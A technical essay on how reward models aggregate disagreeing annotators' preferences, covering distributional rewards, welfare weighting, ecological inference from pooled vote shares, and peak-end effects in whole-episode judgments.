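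Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the system directly on such votes and reliably finds the best system must ignore every split vote. The case of two types gives some intuition. When they split, the odds that type 1 chose A and type 2 chose B, rather than the reverse, are exp(G₁ − G₂). The difference G₁ − G₂ can take any value for a given mean gap, so the direction of the split doesn't reveal the mean. The theorem doesn't apply when developers first fit a separate reward model for each type.

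### Quality thresholds and response times

Some remedies describe each response by a spread of rewards as well as a mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this in distributional preference learning. In one version, annotators' rewards for a response follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, and the model learns both from pooled comparisons through the formula

P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

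A developer can then avoid divisive responses by scoring each one at the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution. On the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of jailbreaks. Scoring at the 1st percentile reduced this to 20.3% with one version of the method and to 13.4% with another, which predicts probabilities for a fixed set of reward levels. Both versions lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy on helpfulness. Both did worse than the standard model when the researchers scored responses by their predicted means, so the gain came from using the low percentile and not from a better estimate of the mean.

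Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that comparisons alone don't determine r and s. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the result of the formula unchanged. Doubling also preserves the ranking of the responses, but there are often too few comparisons to determine the ranking either. For example, three responses give three win rates, but the model has four unknowns even after fixing the zero and the unit of the scale.

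Their solution adds two yes-or-no labels for each response, stating whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Suppose we know the share of annotators who would place the response above each threshold, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to those shares. The normal model implies r − τ₁ = s z₁ and r − τ₂ = s z₂. Solving the two equations gives

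s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 84% of annotators place a response above 0 and 50% place it above 2, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the response's mean and standard deviation are both 2. If 69% place it above 0 and 50% place it above 2, the mean is still 2 but the standard deviation is 4.

Fang and colleagues trained models on four preference datasets with several votes per pair. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and HelpSteer3 labels, the Bradley-Terry model reached 79.4% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and the normal model without thresholds reached 78.7%. Adding thresholds raised accuracy to between 79.9% and 83.8%. When the researchers trained a language model against the reward models, scores soon fell for the normal model without thresholds but held up better for the models with thresholds.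 Using half the threshold labels reduced accuracy only slightly.

These gains may not come from a better account of disagreement, because the threshold labels didn't come from annotators. Fang and colleagues generated them with an existing reward model or with DeepSeek language models as judges. One judge's verdict on a response doesn't directly show how much people disagree about it, and some of the improvement could come from the judge's knowledge passing into the new model. The gains also weren't uniform, since on the MultiPref dataset the version with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2% on a second benchmark, PPE-P, compared with 59.3% for Bradley-Terry.

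Collecting the labels from annotators would fix this, but it would amount to a three-point rating scale, and different people may place the thresholds differently. The formula also requires the values people assign to a response to be normally distributed. If a response is worth +1 to 70% of people and −4 to the other 30%, the same 70% would place it above both −2 and 0, and the formula would divide by zero.

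Response times are another way to measure strength of preference, and they work with anonymous annotators. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches the threshold for one of the two responses. The reward gap sets the drift, which is the average rate of accumulation, so people with strong preferences tend to decide faster. The paper derives an unbiased estimator of the average drift across annotators, which is the mean reward gap.

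If we set the thresholds so that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator with a gap of −4 takes on average about half as long as one with a gap of +1. The 30 annotators who prefer B would therefore stand out by their speed, but speed would not distinguish two groups with gaps of +0.07 and −0.07. Times also depend on how fast someone reads, how long the responses are and whether the annotator took a break. A developer who attributes all of that variation to strength of preference will introduce a new error into the estimate of the mean reward.

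### Averaging personal rewards

If the dataset records who made each choice, the developer can fit a reward for each annotator or annotator type and then average these rewards. Shirali and colleagues suggest relabeling the comparisons with this average, so that any standard method, including DPO, can train on them. Split votes are no longer a problem, because each vote helps fit the reward of the person who cast it.

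Getting enough data per person is difficult. An annotator with a gap of −4 has about a 70% chance of choosing B in all of 20 such comparisons, and if that happens, the best-fitting gap is minus infinity. Partial pooling gives a finite answer but can understate a strong minority preference. Grouping similar annotators is a compromise. Aouad and colleagues tried this on digital twins that had each labeled only five pairs, using a method that sorts annotators into types while fitting a reward for each type. Two types gave better results than the standard loss, but three or five did worse than two. The sign estimator, which doesn't use annotator identities, did better than every version of the grouping method.

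Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted personal rewards for 2,387 annotators in Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences between chatbot responses. To make this manageable, they described each response with 15 features and estimated one weight per feature for each person. The personal rewards, and therefore their average, omit preferences that depend on anything else.

### Disagreement about the target

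All these methods aim at the mean reward or its ranking, and some researchers think that a reward model should aim for something else.

Shirali and colleagues argue that there are fewer suitable rules for combining annotators' rewards than there seem to be. An annotator's comparisons show only the differences between their rewards, so adding a constant to all of one person's rewards changes none of their choices. A rule for combining rewards is therefore well defined only if such additions leave its ranking unchanged. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, any such rule that scores each response from its own rewards must be a weighted sum, such as the average.

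Maximizing the reward of the worst-off person fails this test. Suppose two people value response A at 0 and 4 and response B at 2 and 3. B is better for the worst-off person, who gets 2 instead of 0. Now add 5 to both of the first person's rewards. The values become 5 and 4 for A and 7 and 3 for B, so A is now better for the worst-off person, although neither person's preferences have changed. B's average reward is half a point higher in both cases.

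A shared reference point removes the arbitrary constants, which limits what this result rules out. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure how much better or worse off each person is than if the system had picked between the two responses at random. Adding a constant to someone's rewards doesn't change that difference, so protecting the worst-off makes sense again, provided that one unit of reward means the same for everyone. Their method maximizes average welfare while keeping everyone at or above a minimum level. They prove that the solution is still a weighted average, with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below that minimum.

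A floor on each person's welfare can greatly reduce the average. On the single pair with 70 and 30 annotators, always choosing B gives the majority a welfare of −0.5 and the minority +2, for an average of +0.25. If nobody may do worse than under random choice, the system must choose at random, and the average falls to zero. A real system handles many questions, so someone who loses on one can gain on another. Even so, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that some Community Alignment annotators ended up worse off than under random choice, both when the system maximized average welfare and when it learned from pooled comparisons. Floors prevented this but lowered the average, and a small number of people accounted for most of the reduction. These findings are calculations from the fitted preferences, not reports from people who used the systems.

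Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight, and they describe the choice of weights as a social question, not a purely technical one. Their theorem allows unequal weights but does not specify them.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) replace the single reward with a small set of weighted reward models. They train the set so that, for every pair of responses A and B, the weighted share of models that score A higher matches the share of annotators who prefer A. They call such a set pairwise calibrated. A developer can train one system per reward model, then show users several answers, let them pick a system, or choose a system at random according to the weights. The method needs several votes per pair but not the annotators' identities. Many different sets would match the same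 vote shares, and Halpern and colleagues don't try to identify which one describes the real annotators.

The set of reward models can be small even if the population is huge. If we could copy the rewards of k randomly chosen annotators, the squared error in the share preferring A would average at most 1/(4k), so 25 reward models would keep the typical error to 10 percentage points or less. But nobody can observe those rewards, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in the worst case, unless P = NP. Instead, they train the models one at a time, each on the errors left by its predecessors. On four datasets, two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single reward that predicts the same winner every time. That is a fairly weak baseline, since a single Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60% vote share by learning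 a small reward gap.

Calibration also treats every vote as a lasting preference. For the 70 and 30 annotators, it would give about 52% of the weight to models that prefer A, although 70% of the annotators prefer it. This happens because random error makes the observed vote closer to even than their actual preferences. And the minority's weight doesn't depend on how much its members care. Whether this is a flaw depends on the system's purpose. If it is meant to reflect the range of opinion, each person should arguably count once, however strongly they feel.

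A set of complete reward functions can also represent whether the same people are dissatisfied repeatedly, which a separate distribution for each response can't. Suppose a conversation has two turns, and each turn pleases half the annotators and annoys the other half. The distribution of rewards for each turn is the same whether one half is annoyed both times, which is unfair to them, or the halves swap, which leaves everyone equally well off. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, address this by searching for reward functions that each satisfy a different compatible set of comparisons. Their algorithm goes through the comparisons in random order, keeping only the candidates that agree with each annotator's choice and skipping any comparison that would eliminate all the remaining candidates. Repeating this with new orders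 resolves conflicts in favor of different people. They prove that, if the annotators' choices contain no random error, the best system for each group is among those that such a search aims to find, although with real annotators some apparent conflicts will be mistakes.

Gârbacea goes further and argues that each user should have a personal reward. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like caveats, a system that adapts to each user's preference can satisfy both groups. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15–30% from personalization on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized language models, but also acknowledges serious objections. A system that learns someone's values and weaknesses could manipulate them or keep confirming what they already believe, and regulators would find it harder to audit a system that behaves differently for each user.

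Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which users could choose the tone, length and technical level of answers, while factual accuracy and protections against harm would stay the same for everyone. Personalization on value-laden topics, which fall in between, would require transparency and user control.

This proposal reduces the need for averaging but doesn't remove it. In the Pell Grant example, a system that knew which students had low incomes could tell them about the grant without bothering anyone else. But a new user has no history, so the system must start from some estimate of what people in general want. Rules that apply to everyone still need a single standard, and annotators also disagree about what counts as harmful.

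## Ecological inference: estimating group preferences from pooled labels

Fitting a separate reward for each annotator requires knowing who made each choice, but a developer may have only part of this information. For example, a company that supplies annotators might report that a fifth of the people who labeled a batch live in a certain region, without saying which votes were theirs. If this share differs between batches, comparing the pooled votes across batches gives some information about how each group votes.

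Social scientists call this kind of estimation ecological inference, and they need it mainly because ballots are secret. Lawyers use it in US voting-rights cases to show how racial groups vote. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (Cannon and Rosenman, 2026) used it to estimate which groups in Los Angeles backed the winning city council candidates. Nobody appears to have published an application to reward-model labels, so the one here is a proposal with made-up numbers.

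### Robinson's warning

Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) showed how misleading group-level data can be. In the 1930 US census, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 among people aged 10 and over. The correlation between the percentages of Black and illiterate residents was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across nine larger regions.

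For immigrants, even the sign of the correlation changed. About 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of native-born people, a correlation of +0.118 among individuals. But states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, a correlation of −0.526 across states, probably because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate.

A state's totals give the number of immigrants and the number of illiterate people, but many different numbers of illiterate immigrants would fit those totals. Robinson derived how the correlation across areas, r_e, relates to the correlation across people, r:

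r_e = (r − r_w √((1 − η_X²)(1 − η_Y²))) / (η_X η_Y)

Here r_w is the average correlation within areas, and η_X and η_Y measure how strongly each trait clusters by area, from 0 to 1. If r is 0.20, r_w is 0.15 and both traits have an η of 0.3, the correlation across areas is 0.71. Dividing by the two small η values magnifies a modest difference between r and r_w.

### Two batches of preference labels

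Suppose annotators compare responses in style A with responses in style B. Some annotators belong to group G, and the developer knows G's share of each batch but sees only the total vote:

| Batch | Annotators in G | Votes for A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 58% |
| 2 | 80% | 37% |

Let X be G's share of a batch and T the share of votes for A. If everyone casts the same number of votes, then

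T = X b_G + (1 − X) b_O

where b_G is the share of G's votes that go to A and b_O is the same share for the other annotators. Each batch gives one equation with two unknowns.

The sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis pointed out in 1953 that such an equation still limits the answer, because both shares must lie between 0 and 1:

max(0, (T − (1 − X)) / X) ≤ b_G ≤ min(1, T / X)

In batch 2, the others can supply at most 20 of the 37 percentage points for A, so at least 17 must come from G, which is 21% of G's votes. If all 37 points come from G, its support is 46%. By the same reasoning, the others' support in batch 1 is between 47.5% and 72.5%. For the smaller group in each batch, the bounds are 0 and 100%, so they are uninformative.

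The Duncan-Davis bounds are safe because they assume only that the totals are right, but they are often too wide to be useful. If the two batches are equally large, G's support for A across both lies between 17% and 57%, and the others' between 38% and 78%. G's support could be anywhere from 61 points lower than the others' to 19 points higher.

### Goodman's regression

The statistician Leo Goodman proposed a way to get a single estimate, also in 1953. Goodman's regression assumes that each group's support is the same in every batch, apart from variation unrelated to the mix. Rearranging the equation for T then gives a straight line:

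T = b_O + (b_G − b_O) X

The height of the line at X = 0 is the support among the others, and its height at X = 1 is the support in G. From batch 1 to batch 2, X rises by 0.6 and T falls by 0.21, so the slope is −0.35. Extending the line in both directions gives 65% support among the others and 30% in G. With more than two batches, least-squares regression fits the line.

This extrapolation can go badly wrong if no batch comes close to containing only one group. *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (King, 1997) mentions earlier methods that produced impossible results, such as a turnout of −20% among African Americans. A single unusual batch can also tilt the line. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) simulated 20 voting precincts in which a group's true support for a candidate was 50%, and the regression estimated it almost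 perfectly. Adding one precinct where the group made up 90% of voters and supported the candidate unanimously raised the estimate by more than 40 points, although the group's true support rose to only 53%.

### King's model

The political scientist Gary King combined the regression with the bounds. King's model lets support vary from batch to batch, and treats each batch's pair of values as a random draw from a normal distribution that is cut off at 0 and 1:

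(b_G, b_O) ~ Normal(μ, Σ), restricted to values between 0 and 1

Here μ sets the center of the distribution, and Σ contains the variances and the covariance. The vote in each batch restricts its pair to a line, which is b_O = 0.725 − 0.25 b_G for batch 1 and b_O = 1.85 − 4 b_G for batch 2. The two lines cross at Goodman's estimates, b_G = 0.30 and b_O = 0.65. Two batches are too few to estimate the distribution, which has five parameters. With many batches, the lines usually don't all meet at one point, and the model fits the distribution that best explains them. It then estimates where each batch falls on its own line.

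Kuriwaki and McCartan show that this last step roughly amounts to dividing the regression's errors between the groups. Suppose the overall estimates are 30% and 65%, and a batch that is half G gives A 55% of its votes instead of the expected 47.5%. If support varies equally and independently in both groups, both estimates for that batch rise by 7.5 points. If G's support has twice the standard deviation, G's estimate rises by 12 points and the others' by 3. (These figures ignore the cutoff at 0 and 1.)

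King's model avoids impossible percentages, but it still assumes that support is unrelated to a batch's mix, because it draws every batch from the same distribution. King offers diagnostics and extensions for cases where this assumption fails, and reports that the model performed well in a study of poverty in South Carolina where the true answer was known. However, *Ecological fallacy and covariates* (Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina, 2015) cites a 1998 study by Freedman and colleagues in which King's model and Goodman's regression gave nearly the same estimates, and both were far from the truth.

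### When support varies with the mix

Kuriwaki and McCartan give an example from the 1968 presidential election, in which George Wallace ran as a segregationist. In North Carolina, Wallace won more votes in counties with more Black residents, so the regression suggests that Black voters preferred him. But in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black voters reported voting for him. White support for Wallace was higher in the counties where more Black people lived.

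Researchers call such a dependence on the mix a contextual effect and the resulting error "aggregation bias", although this error differs from the bias that pooling causes in a reward.

Preference data could easily contain contextual effects, because developers often assign prompts by region or language. Batches with many members of G may therefore have different prompts. Suppose batch 2 contains prompts for which style A works badly, so that everyone supports it less:

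| Batch | Support in G | Support among the others | All votes for A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 55% | 58% |
| 2 | 40% | 25% | 37% |

The totals haven't changed, so Goodman's regression still estimates 30% for G and 65% for the others. But in each batch, G's support for A is 15 points higher than the others'. The regression attributes the effect of the prompts to the people in G. Its estimates lie within the Duncan-Davis bounds, so checking them against the bounds would not reveal the error.

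The overall percentages would also be misleading, even if the developer could observe them. A gets a smaller share of G's votes (46%) than of the others' (49%) because most of G's votes are on prompts where A does badly. To compare what the groups want, a developer needs their votes on the same kinds of prompt.

More batches wouldn't necessarily help. Take Goodman's estimates, add k(1 − X) to G's support in each batch and subtract kX from the others'. The total vote changes by

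X × k(1 − X) − (1 − X) × kX = 0

so every batch still lies on the line T = 0.65 − 0.35X. If k is 0, Goodman's estimates are right. If k is 0.35, the two groups vote identically within every batch, and if k is 0.5, the result is the table above. A thousand batches that fit the line perfectly would be consistent with all three.

### The assumption that all the estimates share

Kuriwaki and McCartan set out the condition that Goodman's regression and King's model both need. Each group's expected support must be the same for every mix and every batch size N:

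E[b | X, N] = E[b]

Ecological inference can be treated as a missing-data problem, similar to estimating the effect of a treatment. A patient's records show the outcome with the treatment or without it, never both, so researchers need the choice of treatment to be unrelated to the missing outcome. In ecological inference, the groups' separate votes are missing, and the mix of groups in each pool has to be unrelated to how each group votes.

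The condition is more plausible if it only has to hold among similar batches. Let Z be the known characteristics of a batch, such as the language of its prompts. The weaker condition is

E[b | Z, X, N] = E[b | Z]

so among batches with the same Z, a group's expected support can't depend on the mix or the size. Kuriwaki and McCartan find that no method that produces a single estimate is reliable when this condition fails. When it holds, the expected vote is still a straight line in X for any given Z:

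E[T | Z, X] = f_G(Z) X + f_O(Z)(1 − X)

Suppose the prompts on which A does badly are the Spanish ones, and the developer has four equally large batches:

| Prompts | Annotators in G | Votes for A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 10% | 56.5% |
| English | 30% | 59.5% |
| Spanish | 70% | 35.5% |
| Spanish | 90% | 38.5% |

A single line fitted to all four batches puts support for A at 32.5% in G and 62.5% among the others. But within each language, A's vote rises with G's share. Fitting a separate line for each language gives the correct figures, which are 70% in G and 55% among the others on English prompts, and 40% in G and 25% among the others on Spanish prompts. With the two languages weighted equally, support is 55% in G and 40% among the others.

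Real batches differ in more ways than language. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, present an estimator, first released in 2025, that can use many characteristics at once. It starts with a regression that lets each group's support be a flexible, curved function of Z. Such a regression has so many terms that it needs a penalty to stop it from fitting noise, and the penalty introduces some bias of its own. The estimator therefore calculates a second set of weights, one for each batch, and uses them to correct the regression. For G, each batch contributes

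(predicted support in G × relative number of G members) + weight × (actual vote − predicted vote)

and the estimate is the average of these contributions. The method is "doubly robust", which means that the estimate is still correct with enough data if either the regression or the weights are wrong, as long as the other is right.

No estimator can separate the effect of the group mix from the effect of the prompts if the two always change together. If every English batch were 20% G and every Spanish batch 80% G, as the original two batches might be, controlling for language would leave no variation in the mix. HelpSteer3-Preference has the same problem, because its two annotation companies handled different prompts.

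Even when some variation remains, the estimates can be very noisy. With 1,000 votes in each of the four batches, the estimated difference between the groups within one language would have a standard error of about 11 points, while the true difference is 15 points.

Assigning annotators to batches at random would prevent contextual effects but give every batch nearly the same mix. Election researchers have this problem with gender, because almost every precinct is about half women. A developer could instead recruit batches with different mixes and give each one a random sample of the same prompts. The condition would then hold by design, as long as the members of G in one batch resemble those in another. This might suit a company that can't disclose individual identities for privacy reasons but can report the makeup of each batch.

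### How well the methods work on known cases

Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several methods on party registration in North Carolina, where public records give each voter's race and party. They combined the records into totals for 2,465 precincts and tried to recover the share of each racial group registered as Democrats. The true figures were 73.8% for Black voters and 19.5% for White voters, a difference of 54 points. King's model estimated 72 points. The estimator with covariates, which used education, age, income, population density and distance from a city or university, reduced the error by 6 points. Every method overestimated the difference, partly because Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more likely to be Democrats than Black voters elsewhere.

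Covariates may help little when a group's support varies with the group mix. Kuriwaki and McCartan found this when estimating how many people split their tickets, voting for one party for president and another for the House of Representatives. Biden voters were least likely to split their tickets in precincts where nearly everyone voted for Biden, as were Trump voters in Trump precincts. Those precincts also have the most influence on the regression line, so most estimates were too low. Controlling for a precinct's partisan makeup removes most of the variation that the regression needs.

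Gnaldi and colleagues had a similar result with individual records from a 2012 primary election in Palermo. None of the three methods they compared recovered how turnout differed by sex and age, even with the size of each group included as a covariate. They attribute this to the weak relationship of turnout with both sex and age. Differences between annotator groups could be just as small.

A developer can't observe the missing characteristics, but can estimate how influential they would have to be to change the conclusion. McCartan and Kuriwaki propose a sensitivity analysis that bounds the bias from an omitted characteristic according to how strongly it predicts both the votes and the group mix. Leaving out known characteristics one at a time shows how large that bias might realistically be. In North Carolina, omitting any one of them added less than 10 points of bias, so McCartan and Kuriwaki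 remain confident that Black and White voters register differently.

### Using the direction of the error

When no list of characteristics seems complete, a developer may still know the direction of the contextual effect. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, derive the exact error in Goodman's estimate of the difference between two groups:

Goodman's difference − true difference = δ_W / Var(X)

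Here Var(X) is the variance of G's share across batches, and δ_W is the average covariance, within each group, between a person's vote and G's share of their batch. This covariance is negative if members of the same group support A less in batches with more of G. In the example where everyone supports A less in batch 2, δ_W is −0.0288 and Var(X) is 0.09, so the error is −32 points. The regression estimates that G's overall support is 35 points lower than the others', but the true gap is 3 points.

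The sign of δ_W alone determines whether the true difference is above or below Goodman's estimate. The neighborhood model gives a second bound. It assumes that G and the others support A at the same rate within each batch. For the two batches, it estimates 41% support in G and 54% among the others, a difference of −13 points. This difference is too low if G tends to support A more than the others in the same batch, and too high if G tends to support it less.

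Combining these limits with the Duncan-Davis bounds gives:

| What the developer knows | G's overall support minus the others', in points |
| --- | --- |
| Only the totals | −61 to +19 |
| Within groups, support for A falls as G's share rises | −35 to +19 |
| Within batches, G supports A more than the others do | −13 to +19 |
| The two effects have the same sign, whichever it is | −35 to −13 |

Elzayn and colleagues call the condition in the last row contextual reinforcement. They used it to study Covid-19 vaccination, because a county with many vaccine-hesitant Republicans may also have policies and social norms that discourage everyone from getting vaccinated. They checked the direction of this reinforcement using about one million individual health records linked to voter registration. Their bounds on the vaccination rate were 61% to 81% for Democrats and 33% to 56% for Republicans. The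 range for the difference between the parties was about 67% narrower than the range from the Duncan-Davis bounds alone.

Contextual reinforcement is harder to justify for preference labels, because annotators usually work separately and the prompts in a batch could shift everyone's votes in either direction. In the example, G supports A more than the others within each batch, but support for A falls as G's share rises. These effects have opposite signs, and the range from −35 to −13 misses the true difference of −3. A developer would need at least a small sample of votes with known group membership to check both signs. With the correct signs, the range is −13 to +19, which includes the true difference but does not show which group supports A more overall.

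Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, don't need to know the direction of the contextual effect, but they assume that each group's support changes in a straight line with the mix. This model has four unknown numbers, and the totals determine only three of them. They limit the fourth, which is k in the example, by requiring support to stay between 0 and 100%. If the straight lines in the example hold for every possible mix, k must lie between −0.30 and 0.65. This narrows the range for G's overall support in the two batches from 17–57% to 20–51%.

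The method was tested on 459 datasets with known answers. For the datasets that met the study's criteria, the method's ranges were on average about 45% narrower than the Duncan-Davis bounds, and more than 97% of the ranges contained the true value.

### From group votes to rewards

Even with perfect estimates of each group's vote share, a developer who wants the mean reward has to convert each share into a reward gap before averaging. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if everyone in a group has the same reward gap, that gap is the log odds of the group's vote share.

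If support is 30% in G and 65% among the others, and the two groups are equally large, averaging before or after converting to log odds gives nearly the same result. The two gaps are −0.85 and +0.62, and their mean is −0.11. Averaging the vote shares first gives 47.5%, for which the log odds are −0.10.

The order of converting and averaging matters much more for the 70 annotators with a gap of +1 and the 30 with a gap of −4. Suppose two batches compare the same two responses, with the minority making up 10% of the first batch and 50% of the second. A gets 66.0% of the votes in the first batch and 37.5% in the second. If support within each group doesn't depend on the mix, Goodman's regression correctly estimates support for A at 73.1% in the majority and 1.8% in the minority. Averaging these rates in proportion to the population reproduces the pooled win rate, which wrongly ranks A first.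 Converting each rate to a gap before averaging recovers the mean gap of −0.5, which ranks B first.

The conversion is very sensitive to error when a group is nearly unanimous. Raising the minority's estimated support for A from 1.8% to 2.8% changes its gap from −4.0 to −3.5, and an estimate of zero or below gives no finite gap. With 1,000 votes in each batch, the standard error of the minority's estimate would be about 4 points, and roughly a third of estimates would be negative. The ranking is less sensitive than the size of the gap, since B stays ahead as long as the minority's estimated support for A is below about 9%.

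A developer is also unlikely to have 1,000 votes on one pair of responses. Combining many pairs, such as all the comparisons between two styles, gives more data, but the gaps differ from prompt to prompt. The log odds of the combined vote share therefore generally don't equal the group's mean gap, even if all its members have the same preferences.

The same problem arises when people within a group disagree. G's 30% support could come from members who all have a gap of −0.85, or from two equal halves with gaps of −4 and +0.33, whose mean is −1.83. If votes are anonymous within the group, the developer can't tell which case is true, for the same reason that pooled comparisons can't identify the mean reward of a whole population. Dividing G into smaller groups would help if their members were more alike, but the developer would then need batches in which each smaller group's share varied separately.

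## Scoring a whole episode instead of its moments

Averaging problems can remain even when we know who made each judgment. When one annotator gives a single judgment of a long stretch of behavior, the reward model has to learn how much each moment contributed to it. What the model learns depends on how the annotator combined the moments.

### The additive assumption

Researchers who train reward models usually assume that annotators add up the rewards of all the moments, as Christiano and colleagues did when they fitted a model to judgments of short clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return and report that nearly all later work made the same assumption. The best-known language-model projects treat a whole response as one moment, so there are no separate rewards to add up.

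The assumption is harder to meet with longer clips, but very short ones waste the annotator's time. On simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that single frames would have required many more comparisons than clips to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, and people needed a while to understand even a short clip. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preferences over whole trajectories, which makes it harder to assign credit to individual steps.

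### One score for a long task

AI agents now take up to hundreds of steps to finish a task, and developers often train them on one reward for the whole attempt. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, do this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. An AI judge scores both the completed attempt and each step, and the reward is

reward = attempt score + 2 × mean step score

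The training algorithm, GRPO, runs the agent several times on the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If an attempt beats the average, GRPO makes every step in it more likely, including any mistakes.

Including the mean step score raised success on held-out tasks from 33.6% to 38.8% in one test with presentation software. Repeated runs typically varied by about 2 points, so the gain is encouraging but not conclusive. Wan and colleagues also tried adding each step's own score to that step's reward. Average success fell by 3.4 points with one language model and barely changed with another, so they kept the single reward.

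Raters often give a conversation a single judgment too, usually on the replies to the final prompt, and it's unclear how much that judgment also reflects the earlier turns.

### When a sum is justified

Psychologists and economists have studied the same problem with pleasure and pain. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish instant utility, which is how good or bad a moment feels, from remembered utility, which is how a person evaluates the episode afterward. They also propose a theory of how an episode's total utility depends on its moments.

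Adding up the ratings of an episode's moments makes sense if three fairly simple conditions hold. Inserting a neutral moment must not change the episode's value, and improving a moment must never make the episode worse. Replacing one part of the episode with a better part must also improve the whole, whatever the rest contains. This last condition rules out giving extra weight to the ending, because a part's value would then depend on whether anything came after it. The ratings may still need rescaling first, since a pain rated 8 could be more than four times as bad as a pain rated 2.

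Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) give the example of a series of painful daily injections. If nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of two, total suffering is a sum. They also describe a weaker requirement, temporal monotonicity, under which adding a painful moment must make an episode worse and adding a pleasant one must make it better.

### The peak and the end

People's judgments can violate even this weaker requirement. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had people hold one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C. Most people found the extra 30 seconds less painful, but still painful. When the researchers asked which trial they would rather repeat, a significant majority chose the longer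 one.

Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people short, plotless films, some pleasant and some unpleasant, and had them report their feelings continuously with a slider. *From Experience to Memory* recounts that an average of the most extreme moment and the final moments best predicted how people later rated the whole film, a pattern called the peak-end rule. The slider probably didn't cause this pattern, because people who hadn't used one gave similar overall ratings, according to *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*.

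Katz, Redelmeier and Kahneman tested the peak-end rule on 682 colonoscopy patients (the count given in Coglode's *Peak-End Rule*), divided into two groups. For one group, doctors made the procedure longer but its ending milder by leaving the instrument in place for an extra minute without moving it. They did not explain why. Patients in this group remembered the procedure as significantly less unpleasant.

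*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from such research. The correlation between the peak-end score and people's overall evaluation was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). The duration of the experience had essentially no effect.

But the simple average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end. A correlation of 0.58 also accounts for only about a third of the variation. People may well use a mixture of these measures. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, participants did a demanding mental task, and the peak, the end and the average each helped predict how much effort and discomfort they remembered. The real-time total, which the additive assumption relies on, did not help predict either.

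The rule also seems to depend on the kind of experience. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study of three national samples in which people evaluated ordinary days. Their average feeling, weighted by the length of each activity, best predicted their evaluations, and they largely ignored how the day ended. Another study it cites found that the peak and end mattered less as time passed, with the change coming between three and seven weeks. Most annotators judge an episode immediately, when the rule should be strongest, but few AI transcripts are as intense as a medical procedure.

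No published study seems to have tested the peak-end rule on ratings of chatbots, robots or AI agents. The closest is *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, which studies how people feel after using a word-learning app. Annotators usually judge a record of something that happened to somebody else, so research on remembered pain may not apply to them.

Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, offer more relevant evidence. They point out that the original demonstration of duration neglect didn't involve memory, because people were evaluating lists of other people's discomfort ratings. An annotator reading a transcript is in a similar position. Liersch and McKenzie also found that graphing the ratings eliminated the neglect, so the design of an annotation tool could affect how much weight annotators give to an episode's length.

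### What a reward model learns from a peak-end judge

Suppose an annotator scores two episodes for discomfort, where higher numbers are worse. The first has two moments, rated 2 and 8. The second has the same two moments followed by a third rated 5. If the annotator averages the peak and the end, the first episode scores (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 and the second scores (8 + 5) / 2 = 6.5.

A reward model that assumes sums has to explain why the second episode is 1.5 better. The first two moments are the same in both, so it attributes the whole difference to the third and learns that a moment of discomfort is worth +1.5. The correct value is −5. Other ways of combining the moments lead to different errors:

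| How the annotator combines moments | Score for 2, 8 | Score for 2, 8, 5 | Inferred reward for the extra moment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Worst moment | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Peak and end | 8 | 6.5 | +1.5 |

The error can grow during training. If each moment with discomfort of 5 scores +1.5, ten of them total +15, so training rewards the system for prolonging the episode. The annotator's score would stay at 6.5 no matter how many of these moments were added.

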